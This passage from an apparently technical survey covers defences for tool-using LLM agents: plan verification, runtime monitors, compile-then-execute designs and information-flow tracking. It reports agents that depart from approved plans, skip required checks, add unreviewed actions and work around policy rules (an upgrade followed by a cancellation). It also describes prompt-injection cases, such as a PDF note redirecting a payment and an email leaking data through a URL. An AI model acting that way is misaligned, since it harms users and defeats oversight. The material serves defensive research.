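For each state *s*, the verifier computes a formula Σ(*s*) that describes every combination of values the plan's variables could have in that state. Each transition into *s* contributes its guard and the postcondition of its tool. If two paths lead to the same state, Σ(*s*) allows the values from either path.

The contract check asks whether each call meets its tool's precondition. For a call to tool *a* with arguments *v* under guard *g*, the verifier has to prove

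$$\Sigma(s) \wedge g \Rightarrow P_a(v)$$

where *P* is the precondition. Since Σ(*s*) covers all possible values, the proof holds for results that no tool has returned yet.

The progress check looks for plans that can get stuck. Some set of values must lead to each state, since otherwise the plan contains a branch that can never run. And in every state that has guards, at least one must always be true:

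$$\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow (g_1 \vee \dots \vee g_n)$$

A plan with one branch for bookings less than 24 hours old and another for bookings more than 24 hours old would fail, because neither covers a booking made exactly 24 hours ago.

Checking policy compliance takes more work, because the formulas refer to the history of calls. The verifier therefore keeps a record that He and colleagues call a ghost state, which exists only inside the proof. It contains a step counter, a log of the relevant calls, and a map of which tools' outputs contributed to each variable. At every accepting or halting state, the verifier turns each formula into a claim about this record, and the claim must hold on every path that leads to that state.

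Soteria passes all these conditions to Dafny, an automated program verifier. If a proof fails, the model receives an explanation of what went wrong and revises the plan, up to eight times. If no version passes in full, the agent continues with the version that came closest. To keep plans short, Soteria has a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as a cancellation or refund. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool, and the verifier then uses only the sub-plan's contract.

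### A cancellation that skips a check

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel reservation RES123. The policy in this example has two rules: the agent must confirm that the passenger hasn't flown any of the flights, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The model writes this plan, shown here in shortened form:

```
LOOKUP        resv = Get-Resv(RES123)              -> CHECK_AGE
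CHECK_AGE     hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.created, now)  -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES   if hrs <= 24                         -> DO_CANCEL
              else                                 -> NOT_PERMITTED (halt)
DO_CANCEL     Cancel-Resv(RES123, reason)          -> DONE (accept)
```

The plan passes the progress check, because any number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. But the formula requires a No-Flown call before every cancellation, and on the path to DONE, the ghost state's log has one call to Cancel-Resv and none to No-Flown. Dafny therefore can't prove the claim, and Soteria returns the plan to the model with the name of the broken rule. At this point the agent hasn't called any tool, so it hasn't found out whether the passenger has flown. Without the check, the cancellation would go through, because the airline's own interface doesn't enforce the rule.

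The repaired plan calls No-Flown after the lookup. The formula also requires the answer to be true, so the plan needs a guard that leads away from the cancellation if the answer is false.

A gate enforcing the same rule could have blocked the Cancel-Resv call when it came up. Little would be lost in this case, since the earlier calls only read data. But if the agent had already booked a replacement flight, the customer would be left with two bookings. Gates also can't easily enforce rules about what must happen after a call. For example, one of Soteria's test domains requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate checks the write before the read happens, so it can't confirm that the read will follow. A verifier with the whole plan can check that every path that writes the file also reads it back.

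*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou and Eckhoff, 2026) uses model checking, in which software searches the possible sequences of states for one that breaks a rule. The system extends CaMeL, an earlier defence that turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads outside data. If a plan fails the check, the model checker returns a counterexample, which the agent uses to repair the plan.

### Enforcing the rules while the plan runs

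A proof about a plan covers only runs that follow the plan, and in Soteria's normal mode the model can depart from it because the model still chooses each call. The model sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. For instance, if Hours-Diff returns 26, the branch that leads to the cancellation disappears.

Soteria therefore has a monitor that tests every call before it runs. The monitor checks the tool's precondition, adds the proposed call to the record of what has actually happened, and evaluates the policy formulas on that record. If the model tries to cancel without a No-Flown call, the monitor blocks the cancellation and returns a message naming the call that must come first. This needs no theorem prover because the values are known. After the tool runs, the monitor checks the result against the postcondition and aborts the task if the result doesn't satisfy it, since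 the proofs relied on that postcondition. By then any side effect has already happened. Required follow-up actions, such as reading a file back, can only be checked at the end of the task.

Soteria also has a strict mode, which accepts only fully verified plans and allows only the calls that the plan permits in its current state. Suppose the customer also asks to see reservation RES456, and the model looks it up just before the cancellation. Normal mode allows this because the lookup only reads data and breaks no rule. Strict mode blocks it because the plan has no such step at that point. He and colleagues recommend strict mode for high-stakes work, but they don't report separate results for it.

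### What the verifier and the monitor each contributed

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: 50 in airline customer service, 114 in retail customer service, and 43 longer jobs with files, documents and terminals. They used four models and compared Soteria with an agent without guardrails, an agent with a language model as judge, and agents with two rule-based monitors. Agents using Soteria broke no rules on any task, while the best baseline result was 93% of tasks without a violation. The share of tasks completed without a violation was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher with Soteria than with the best baseline for the same model and benchmark.

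The largest gain came from Claude Opus 4.6 on the retail tasks, where success rose from 46.5% to 90.4%. Without a plan, Opus often looked up everything it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one. A plan that specified the next step largely solved this.

The monitor blocks calls that break the same 98 formulas the evaluation uses to count violations, so the perfect compliance figure is less surprising than it looks. The researchers also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. A run with any violation doesn't count as a success, so the baselines get no credit for some tasks they completed. If violations are ignored, Opus completed 30.2% of the longer tasks without guardrails and 18.6% with Soteria.

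To see what each part contributed, He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without checks | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| + static checks | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| + sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| + monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

The static checks alone prevented only three violations with each model, and adding the monitor eliminated almost all of the rest. A verified plan did little to prevent violations as long as the model could depart from it. But even an unchecked plan helped with the task itself, raising GPT-5.4-mini's success rate to 44%, from 34% for an agent with neither a plan nor guardrails.

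On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 planning rounds when it could use sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it could not. With sub-plans, about half of the rounds succeeded on the first attempt. Sub-plans also changed the remaining errors, which were mostly syntax mistakes that a model can repair more easily than a plan that breaks a policy.

The advantage of checking the whole plan over using a good monitor is less certain. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini, He and colleagues allowed three planning retries instead of eight to save money. Success averaged 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor, and the confidence intervals overlap.

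On the airline tasks, Soteria raised the cost per task from $0.03 without guardrails to about $0.13 with GPT-5.4-mini, and from $0.32 to $0.80 with Opus, because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. On the longer jobs, which need only one plan, Soteria lowered the cost with Opus from $0.97 to $0.43 because the plan cut out wasted steps.

### Compile-then-execute for websites

Soteria's airline agent has a short list of tools with known effects. A web agent uses clicks and keystrokes, and a click can open a product page or submit an order depending on what is on the screen. This makes it hard to write a web agent's program in advance.

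In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) get around this by writing a set of named functions for each website by hand. Each function, such as `search_products`, has a stated input, output, side effects and possible errors. Some call the site's API, and others control a hidden browser where the site has no API.

Their agent, Baya, then works in two phases. In the first, a model reads the user's request, searches the catalogue of functions, writes a Python program and tests it against simulated responses in a sandbox without network access. In the second, a separate process, which has the login details, runs the program on the live site. The model never sees the site's contents, so text in a review or forum post can't make it add a step.

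Errors are a weak point in this separation because the model needs error details to repair a failed program. It can attempt a repair up to three times, using only the old program and a restricted error message. The message may report that a field called `quantity` is missing, but it may not repeat a product description or username, because an attacker could hide instructions there.

Chow and colleagues tested task completion on 581 tasks across four websites, and resistance to prompt injection on 84 attacks across two of them. They compared Baya with two ReAct agents, one of which had the same functions and guidance as Baya as well as a browser. The figures are averages over three models, with one model different in the attack tests:

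| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that influenced the agent | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | $0.70 | 327 s |
| ReAct, browser and functions | 66.7% | 16.2% | $0.34 | 87 s |
| ReAct, browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | $0.16 | 60 s |

The cost doesn't include building and maintaining the functions for each site.

The attack column counts cases in which an injection changed what the agent did along the way, but only one of the 12 combinations of ReAct agent, model and website ever carried out the full attack, in 5.6% of attempts. Baya completed fewer legitimate tasks in some attack tests. On the discussion forum with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 61.1%, while the ReAct agent with functions completed 91.7% and resisted every attack.

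In ordinary use, that ReAct agent beat Baya in three of 12 combinations of model and website, all on the shopping sites. Reordering an item shows why. It takes one click on "Reorder" in a browser, but a program using the site's programming interface has to find the customer, identify the item, create a cart, fill in shipping and billing details and submit the order.

Baya relies on when the model writes the program for protection, and doesn't check the program against a policy as Soteria does. Chow and colleagues aim to stop attacks that add new actions, and they treat attacks that change values as out of scope. For the March invoice, a malicious PDF couldn't make the agent forward the company's mail to a stranger, because the program has no such call. But if the program pays whatever account is on the invoice, the money still goes to account 9026. Someone would have to read the program or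 check it against a rule like the one above to catch this.

An earlier version of Baya wrote its plans as structured data, listing the operations, their parameters and their order. Software can check such a list more easily than Python code. But with Claude Sonnet 4.6, average success across the four sites was 66.9% for the lists and 82.4% for Python. The tasks needed nested requests, page-by-page searches and other logic that the simpler format handled badly. Soteria's language is also limited for the sake of its proofs. A plan can't return to an earlier state, so it can't loop until something changes.

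### Searching generated code for tool names

A team can inspect a program without proving anything about it. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy system of CUGA, IBM's open-source agent. After the model writes code, the system scans it for calls to sensitive tools. If it finds one, the run pauses for a person's approval, unless approval is set to automatic. In the paper's demonstration, a reworded malicious request gets past an earlier filter and the agent writes code to delete a database. The scan finds the call and stops the code before it runs.

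This is cheap and needs no contracts or formulas, but a tool's name leaves out much of what an approver needs to know:

```python
for invoice in unpaid:
    pay(invoice.payee, invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

The scan would find `pay` here, but it couldn't tell how many payments the loop will make or to whom. A scan that looks only for names could also miss a call if the program assembles the tool's name while it runs, for example by joining "pa" and "y". So the harness still needs a gate at the tool itself. Shlomov and colleagues report large gains in task success for their policy system as a whole, but these gains don't measure how many sensitive calls the scan finds or misses.

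### When the rules are wrong

Proving that a plan satisfies the formulas doesn't show that it follows the policy if the formulas leave out part of the policy. One of Soteria's airline rules sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula that He and colleagues list for this rule allows either amount in both cases. A separate formula requires the agent to check that the flight was cancelled or delayed, but doesn't make the amount depend on which it was. A plan that pays $100 per passenger for a delay would satisfy both formulas.

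A formula can also match the written policy but allow actions that defeat its purpose. The airline lets customers cancel business-class reservations. In one test without guardrails, an agent upgraded a passenger to business class and then cancelled the reservation. He and colleagues count this as a violation, but none of their 24 airline formulas forbids the upgrade. An agent that upgraded the passenger, looked up the reservation again, confirmed that no flights had been flown and then cancelled would satisfy all 24. The benchmark gave the original run full credit because it only checked whether the reservation ended up cancelled.

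Contracts can be wrong about the tools as well. On one of Baya's shopping sites, the documentation lists the quantity as optional when adding an item to a wishlist, but the live site returns an error without it. This kind of mistake is easy to notice, but a harmful one might not be. Piet and colleagues warn that if a model builds a site's functions by exploring live pages, where an attacker can leave instructions, a function called `get_reviews` might also send data to the attacker. Every plan that uses it would look harmless and would pass a verifier that relies on the function's contract. Piet and colleagues want people to write such functions by hand or validate them before any agent can use them.

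### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

Some requests don't contain enough information for a plan. If an employee asks an agent to read her email and do whatever her manager wants, the steps are in the email. The agent has to read it before planning, and at that point it is taking instructions from data.

Piet and colleagues examined how common such tasks are in WebArena, a benchmark of 860 tasks on simulated websites. Six annotators judged whether someone could write a program for each task from the request and a description of the site's functions. They judged that an ordinary program would be enough for 81% of the tasks. The other 19% needed a language model to interpret text, but the sequence of steps could still be fixed in advance.

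These figures depend on each site having a complete set of functions, which real sites often lack. The discussion forum's own programming interface supports only 33% of its tasks. Benchmark tasks are also clearer than many real requests, so the zero is probably better evidence about WebArena than about office work.

Even when planning is possible, a fixed program handles surprises badly. Piet and colleagues give the example of a search for "COVID location tracker" that finds nothing because the project's description leaves out the word "tracker". A ReAct agent would then try a shorter search, but a fixed program would do so only if its author had planned for an empty result. Piet and colleagues suggest that the agent should stop and report the problem, ask the user for clarification and write a new program, or switch to a ReAct loop with reduced permissions if the user agrees.

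*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no study that offers guarantees in advance for plans that an agent assembles as it goes. Soteria and CaMeLoT check plans that a model writes for a single task, but those plans must be complete before they run. The survey proposes two ways to extend such checks. A system could verify a general template once and check that each new plan fits it, much as Soteria reuses its sub-plans. Or it could check each new step against the steps so far, without checking later ones.

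### A model call inside the plan

Tasks that need a language model to interpret text create a different problem for an inspector. If an agent has to find reviews that complain about small ear cups, searching for the word "small" will miss most of them, so the program can call a model for this step. In Baya, such a model has no tools and can only return a value. An injection can't make the model start a new action, but it can make it return the wrong value. Piet and colleagues describe a program that asks a model whether a code change is valid and approves the change if the answer is yes. Even though the model can only answer yes or no, malicious text in the code could change its answer from no to yes.

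When a step leaves a choice to a model, the plan shows only a label for the step's output. Soteria lets the planner attach conditions to that output. For example, when a model chooses flights for a group, the plan can require at least one flight and enough seats on each. The verifier assumes these conditions will hold, and the harness checks them when the step runs. If the model's output keeps failing them, the task stops. But a flight with enough seats would pass even at three times the price of another, because these conditions don't cover price.

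*Lean4Agent* (2026) statically checks whole workflows, and it also assumes that a model step can produce a correct output if it receives a correct input. Passing the check shows that the steps fit together, but not that the model will produce correct outputs.

Only 13 of Baya's 627 programs contained a model call, and 11 (1.8%) made one during the run, though annotators judged that about 16% of the tasks on the same four websites need one. Chow and colleagues told Baya to prefer ordinary code where it could, and 17% of its programs used a function that finds similar strings of text. Ordinary code keeps more of the program readable, but some of those programs may have compared strings when the task required understanding what the text meant.

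The invoice program could also need a model call inside `read_attachment` to pick out the account number, because suppliers lay out their PDFs differently. The plan could require a valid account number in the right format, but both account 4471 and account 9026 would meet that condition. The comparison with the supplier record would still stop the payment, because it checks the number the model returned, regardless of how the model chose it.

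## How closely the run follows the plan that was shown

Suppose an employee reads and approves the agent's plan for the March invoice before anything runs. The plan has five steps: find the email, read the PDF, compare the account number with the supplier record, pay, and send a confirmation. How much she knows about the run depends on how the harness uses the plan. If a program enforces it, the comparison will happen before the payment. But many agents only add the plan to the model's prompt, and the model then chooses each call in the usual loop.

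### How often agents keep to a plan in the prompt

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, using three open models on four benchmarks. The tasks were household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), jobs on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena), and bug reports from real software projects (SWE-bench Verified). The model first chose one of four kinds of plan: predefined (a fixed list), sequential (may change as results come in), hierarchical (splits the task into subgoals), or search (lists competing approaches). The model then wrote the plan, and a standard ReAct loop received it as text.

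Afterwards, an ordinary program compared each plan with the run. It discarded text that described no action, then matched the remaining steps to the agent's actions, using each benchmark's own rules to identify what a step does and to which object. A run counted as following its plan only if every step the program could score had a matching action, in the planned order. Other actions could come in between. For example, one plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent visited a second countertop before it found the mug, but this didn't count against the run.

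These are the shares of runs that kept their plan:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45%, which leaves out the WebArena results and Gemma's result on SWE-bench. For WebArena, the body text gives 66% to 69%, which doesn't match the paper's table.

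Agents kept long plans much less often than short ones. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept 73% of its shortest plans, 39% of those with four or five steps, and 6% of those with more than ten. Part of this decline comes from the scoring, because one missed step fails the whole plan. An agent with a 90% chance of keeping each step would keep 73% of three-step plans but only 28% of twelve-step plans. The measured decline is steeper. Long plans also tended to be hierarchical, and agents rarely kept hierarchical plans. In addition, each run was limited to 24 actions.

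The percentages are rough, because it is often unclear whether a run followed its plan. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's kappa with each of them was about the same, at 0.31 and 0.34.

A plan that reads well is also weak evidence that the task will succeed. Oota and colleagues had a language model grade the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing the runs. DeepSeek-V4's plans for the standard loop averaged 2.84, but the agent completed 48% of the tasks. The correlation between a plan's grade and success was at most 0.18 for every model and kind of plan.

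### When a departure matters

Suppose the agent finds a bank receipt in the mailbox showing that a colleague has already paid Alder Paper, so it stops. In another run, it reads the grey note in the PDF, skips the comparison and pays account 9026. The program would mark both runs as departures because they leave out planned steps, although the employee would welcome only the first. Now suppose the agent completes all five steps and also forwards the mailbox to a stranger. The program would mark this run as following the plan, because its rule doesn't count extra actions.

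Some of the departures in the study were allowed, because a sequential plan is defined as one whose later steps the agent can revise. The program still scores the run against the first version. Allowed revisions can't explain all the departures, since DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 kept only 26% to 30% of their predefined plans on Mind2Web and SWE-bench, and those plans were supposed to stay fixed.

Another way to score a run is to compare it with the latest version of the plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) does this with a language model as judge, and gives full marks to an agent that had to replan if it then followed the revised plan exactly. This is fairer to the agent but less useful to the employee, who approved the original plan and may never have seen the revision.

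Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, with four models and eight variations in the plan. The standard plan has four phases: navigate the code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch it, and validate the patch. Their compliance score combines three measures:

$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

*PPC* is the share of planned phases that appear in the run, and *POC* is the share that first appear in the right order. *PPF* falls if the agent does kinds of work that aren't in the plan. An agent that reads the code, patches it and submits skips two of the four planned phases, so *PPC* and *POC* are both 0.5 and the score is 0.63. An agent that completed all four phases and also uploaded the source code to a stranger would score 0.93, because one unplanned kind of work only lowers *PPF* to 4/5. The score is useful for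 studying how agents work, but a high score doesn't rule out a harmful extra step.

Some departures from the plan in these runs look sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easier bugs, where the bug report tended to contain enough information to find the fault, and it followed the plan more closely on harder ones. After Liu and colleagues excluded bugs whose outcome varied between identical runs, each model still had between 4 and 16 bugs that it fixed only without a plan. In these cases, the agents with a plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and kept failing it. The agents without a plan skipped the test and patched the bug correctly, though they may have seen the fix in training.

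All four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than without one. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success further, which suggests that an agent can lose track of the plan as its context fills up. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial".

A run can also match a plan because the agent would have worked that way without it. With no plan in the prompt, Devstral-small still went through the same four phases in most runs. When the plan put patching the bug before writing a reproduction test, the model still wrote the test first. So a team that tests an agent only on familiar plans learns little about whether it would follow an unusual one, such as a plan with an extra check before payment. None of the seven models in these two studies was among the strongest available in 2026, and stronger models may follow plans more closely.

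### What enforcement added

Oota and colleagues also built a separate executor for each kind of plan. The predefined executor runs a fixed list in order and never replans, for example, while the hierarchical one passes each subgoal to a worker. The table shows the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4 completed when it had a plan only as text, when the executor matched the kind of plan it had chosen, and when the best single executor handled every task:

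| Benchmark | Plan as text | Matching executor | Best single executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |

The search executor achieves the rise from 48% to 92% reported in the abstract by running up to four candidate plans, each in a fresh copy of the environment, and keeping the best run. This works in a simulation, but a company can't make several attempts at a real action, such as paying an invoice, and keep only the best one.

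The matching executor better shows what enforcement adds, and its effect varied widely. It raised Gemma's success rate on ALFWorld from 15% to 56% but did not improve DeepSeek-V4's on WebArena. Even this comparison doesn't isolate enforcement, because the executors write their own plans, and the hierarchical and search executors generally call the model more often than the standard loop.

Execution of an enforced plan may also stop partway. The predefined executor completed every step of its plan in 54% to 73% of ALFWorld tasks, 3% to 9% of Mind2Web tasks and about 1% of SWE-bench tasks. The sequential executor completed every step on ALFWorld, but it can rewrite the remaining steps as it goes. Someone who approved the first version would know that the agent works one step at a time, but not which steps it will take.

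### Prompt text, monitor or program

If the plan is only text in the prompt, the agent can respond freely to anything unexpected, but nothing makes it compare the account numbers before it pays.

A monitor can enforce specific rules during the run and leave the agent free to choose its other steps. Soteria's normal mode works this way, and He and colleagues also have it warn the model about any rules that the verifier could not prove. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes a shop's agent that tries to issue a refund before checking that the returned goods have arrived. The monitor blocks the refund. The customer hasn't shipped the goods, so the agent changes its plan and asks for confirmation of the return. A reader of the original plan couldn't have predicted that request, but could have known that no refund would go out before the check.

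Monitors take work to maintain, and some act too late. *Cadence* (2026) describes a rule-based monitor for coding agents that developers have to adjust by hand for each new agent, because each agent has its own set of actions. Another monitor has a language model review the run every few steps while the agent keeps working. This saves time, but a serious mistake can become unrecoverable before the review ends, so this kind of monitor can remind an agent of its plan but can't hold a payment for review.

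The agent may also add steps that nobody reviewed. In the errand, it could read the note in the PDF and decide to update Alder Paper's bank details in the supplier record. If it then compared the invoice with the record, both would show account 9026, and the payment would pass the check. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats authorizing changes made during a run as a separate problem from checking the initial plan. If changes were authorized separately, approval of the five steps wouldn't cover a change to the supplier record.

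The strictest options are to run the plan as a fixed program, as Baya does, or to allow only planned calls, as in Soteria's strict mode. A program that has to handle every unexpected situation can become long. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), programs for agents that operate a computer through its screen averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents call ordinary tools. Of the 40 branches, 24 depend on a language model's answer during the run, so a reviewer can read both paths but can't know which one the program will take.

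The target of a click can also remain undetermined until the run. In a design that *Secure-CUA* examines, the program contains a description of the button to click, and a vision model finds the button's position on the screen when the program reaches that step.

A harness can restrict some parts of a task more tightly than others. For the invoice, the agent could search the mailbox in any way, since searching changes nothing. The comparison and the payment could run as a fixed program, and any change to the supplier record could require its own approval.

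### Steps that are ready but not needed

An agent can follow its plan exactly and still do work that nobody asked for. Software that runs a plan often starts each step as soon as its inputs exist. *LazyAgent* (Heng, 2026) distinguishes steps that are ready in this sense from steps that the current request needs.

The difference matters most for standing plans, which a team writes once and uses for many requests. Suppose the office assistant has a monthly plan that pays every supplier and compiles an office spending report from last month's bank statement. If the employee asks only for the report, the payments may be ready to run, but the report doesn't depend on them.

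LazyAgent finds the needed steps by working backwards from the request. It marks the step that produces the requested output, then the steps which that one depends on, and so on. A step depends on another if it uses the other's result, if the result decides whether it may run, or if the plan puts the other step first. The search leaves out steps that have already finished and steps whose conditions have failed. If *D* is the set of marked steps, a step *n* may run only if

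$$\text{ready}(n) \wedge n \in D$$

The search visits each step and each link between steps at most once, without calling a model. LazyAgent repeats it when something changes, such as when a step finishes or the agent adds one. As long as the plan and the request stay the same and no finished result becomes invalid, *D* can only shrink. Before the run, a reviewer could therefore list every step the request might cause.

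Heng illustrates this with Montage, software that assembles survey images into mosaics of the sky. One recorded workflow has 58 jobs, 19 for each of three colour bands and a final one that combines them. Suppose an astronomer wants only the image for band 2. Working backwards from that image reaches only the 19 jobs for band 2.

The comparison was with an eager executor, which runs any job that is ready and stops once it has the requested image. The most expensive work is the first stage, in which twelve jobs project the survey plates onto a common grid. These jobs use 98% of the workflow's CPU time, and all twelve are ready at the start, though band 2 needs only four of them. The requested image comes from the last job in its chain, so the eager executor had run almost everything by the time it could stop:

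| Request | Eager executor | LazyAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Band 2 image | 56 jobs, 5,580 CPU-seconds | 19 jobs, 1,405 CPU-seconds |
| Colour mosaic | 58 jobs, 5,586 CPU-seconds | 55 jobs, 5,581 CPU-seconds |

For band 2, LazyAgent used 74.8% less CPU time. An eager executor that happened to finish band 2 first would also have stopped after 19 jobs, but LazyAgent runs the same 19 in any order. The colour mosaic needs nearly the whole workflow, so LazyAgent could save almost no CPU time on it.

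If the requested result never arrives, nothing triggers the eager executor to stop early. In another test, the request was to fix one of several bugs in a release plan, and none of the candidate patches worked. The eager executor used 356 seconds of computing time because it went on to work on the other bugs, while LazyAgent used 4.7 seconds.

How much this would save in practice depends on how much of a plan people usually ask for. Over 303 requests on 154 recorded workflows, LazyAgent used 42% less CPU time than the eager executor. But there is no public record of which outputs people request, so Heng generated the requests by rule. A plan that a model writes for a single task has much less to cut. In the plans Heng ran from DataSciBench, a data-science benchmark, 137 of the 139 steps served the task. *LazyAgent* is a preprint by a single author at the company Tote AI, and the results come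 from the author's own tests.

These tests measure efficiency, not safety. Heng writes that deferral "is not a safety mechanism", and LazyAgent requires separate authorization for irreversible steps. If the request is to pay the March invoice, the payment step is needed whether the money goes to account 4471 or 9026, so confirming that the step is needed would not catch a payment to the wrong account.

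Working backwards can remove a safety check. Suppose the plan includes a step that compares the account numbers, but the payment doesn't use its result or have to wait for it. The search from the payment would never reach the comparison, so LazyAgent would skip it, even though the employee saw it in the plan she approved. To prevent this, the plan has to make the payment conditional on the result of the comparison.

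## Inspecting retrieval and tracing what it returns into later calls

Two of the four calls in the Alder Paper errand, searching the mailbox and opening the PDF, only read data. They change nothing outside the agent, so most gates would let them through. But by the time the harness holds the payment, the PDF may already have determined where the money would go.

A read can also do harm directly, because the request carries data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that looks up its user's account number and then reads an email to summarize it. The email tells the agent to fetch a web page whose address includes that number. When the agent fetches the page, whoever runs the server receives the number. A search query can leak data in the same way. If the office assistant searched the web for "Alder Paper unpaid invoice €1,840", the search company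 would learn about the debt.

### What an inspector can check before a read

Before a retrieval runs, the harness can inspect the query, the source and whose access rights the agent is using. It could refuse a web address that contains a number from the company's bank records, or limit a mailbox search to one supplier. But it can't yet inspect the content that the retrieval will return. In Dongol's formal model, the monitor uses the source's name and its record of earlier steps to decide on a read, so it reaches the same decision whether the email is an invoice or an attack.

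The harness can still limit what happens after the read. Dongol studies a "fence", which takes tools away from the agent when it first reads untrusted content. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that if the fence covers every tool an injection could call and never gives them back, an attacker sees the same messages as if the model had ignored every injection. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the attacker can't observe timing. The fence also has to take effect early enough. In one example, the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses its ability to send messages, so an injection can make it send one before the tools are removed.

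In the errand example, a fence around `pay` would block calls to it as soon as the agent opened the mailbox, so the agent could never pay the invoice. Dongol points out that the security proof doesn't account for this kind of loss of functionality, since a monitor that denies every call also counts as secure.

Some tools read data and send it in a single call. One test tool in *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company. A gate that considers only what the agent has read so far would allow this call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. APPA, the paper's access-control system, therefore has each tool declare in advance what kind of data it returns, and checks the call as if that data had already arrived. It then checks the actual result before the model sees it, in case the declaration was wrong.

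### A variable where the account number will be

If the agent writes a program before it reads the mail, the payment looks like this:

```python
pay("Alder Paper", invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

An approver can't object to account 9026 at this point, because the call contains only a placeholder. The harness could approve the call on condition that the value has a certain type and source, such as a valid account number from the company's supplier record. The program can then run without a pause, but the approval excludes only values that fail the condition. If the condition names the PDF as the source, 4471 and 9026 both meet it.

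Another option is to inspect the call again once the value is known. When a call needs special permission, APPA ties that permission to the filled-in call, much like the hashed approvals described earlier. In Dongol's example of a looser rule, an injected call sends private data using the user's approval of a reply, and the monitor then blocks the reply. The drawback of a second inspection is that someone or something has to make a decision in the middle of the run.

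The harness could also refuse any call with a placeholder in an important argument. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) tested a check that accepts a recipient, file path or network address only if it appears word for word in the user's request. It blocked all 50 attacks in one test set but also rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks, in which the user had referred to a person or service by another name. With this check, the employee in the errand would have to type the account number herself.

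The first two options work well together. A reviewer can approve the plan with a condition on the number's source, and the harness can compare the actual number with the supplier record just before payment. Both checks require the harness to track where each value came from.

### How CaMeL tracks a value

Researchers often compare their defences with CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. CaMeL applies information-flow control, a method of tracking how data moves through a program. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, traces this method to work from the 1970s.

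CaMeL uses two models, following a 2023 proposal by Willison. One sees the user's request and writes a program. The other, the quarantined model, reads untrusted text and, like the models that Baya's programs can call, has no tools. Since a malicious document can still supply a bad value to a planned step, CaMeL also attaches a record to every value, which, as Nikolaou and Eckhoff explain, lists its sources and who may read it. With the invoice, this would work as follows:

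1. The program contains the name "Alder Paper", which has the employee as its source.
2. The agent opens the PDF, and the interpreter (the ordinary software that runs the program) records that its contents came from outside mail.
3. The quarantined model finds the account number in the PDF, and the number keeps the PDF's record.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter runs the policy for `pay`, a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their records. If the policy requires a trusted source for the account number, it denies the call.

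The third step is easy to get wrong. According to *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), CaMeL's released code lost the label when the quarantined model extracted a value, and 23.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with none in CaMeL's strict mode.

Other systems search earlier tool outputs for the text of an argument instead of carrying a record with each value, which makes them easier to add to an existing agent. But *AGATE* (2026), a defence that relates each action to its authorization and its data, identifies two problems with content-based checks: agents rewrite values, and they sometimes have good reason to reuse outside text. For example, an account number with its spaces removed might no longer match the PDF it came from.

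### SPA: labelling the plan before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies during the run, while *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) labels the whole plan in advance. *SPA* focuses on agents that keep memory between requests. In its example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday to pay the invoice they discussed. A false account number that arrived on Monday does no harm until the agent uses it to make the payment on Tuesday.

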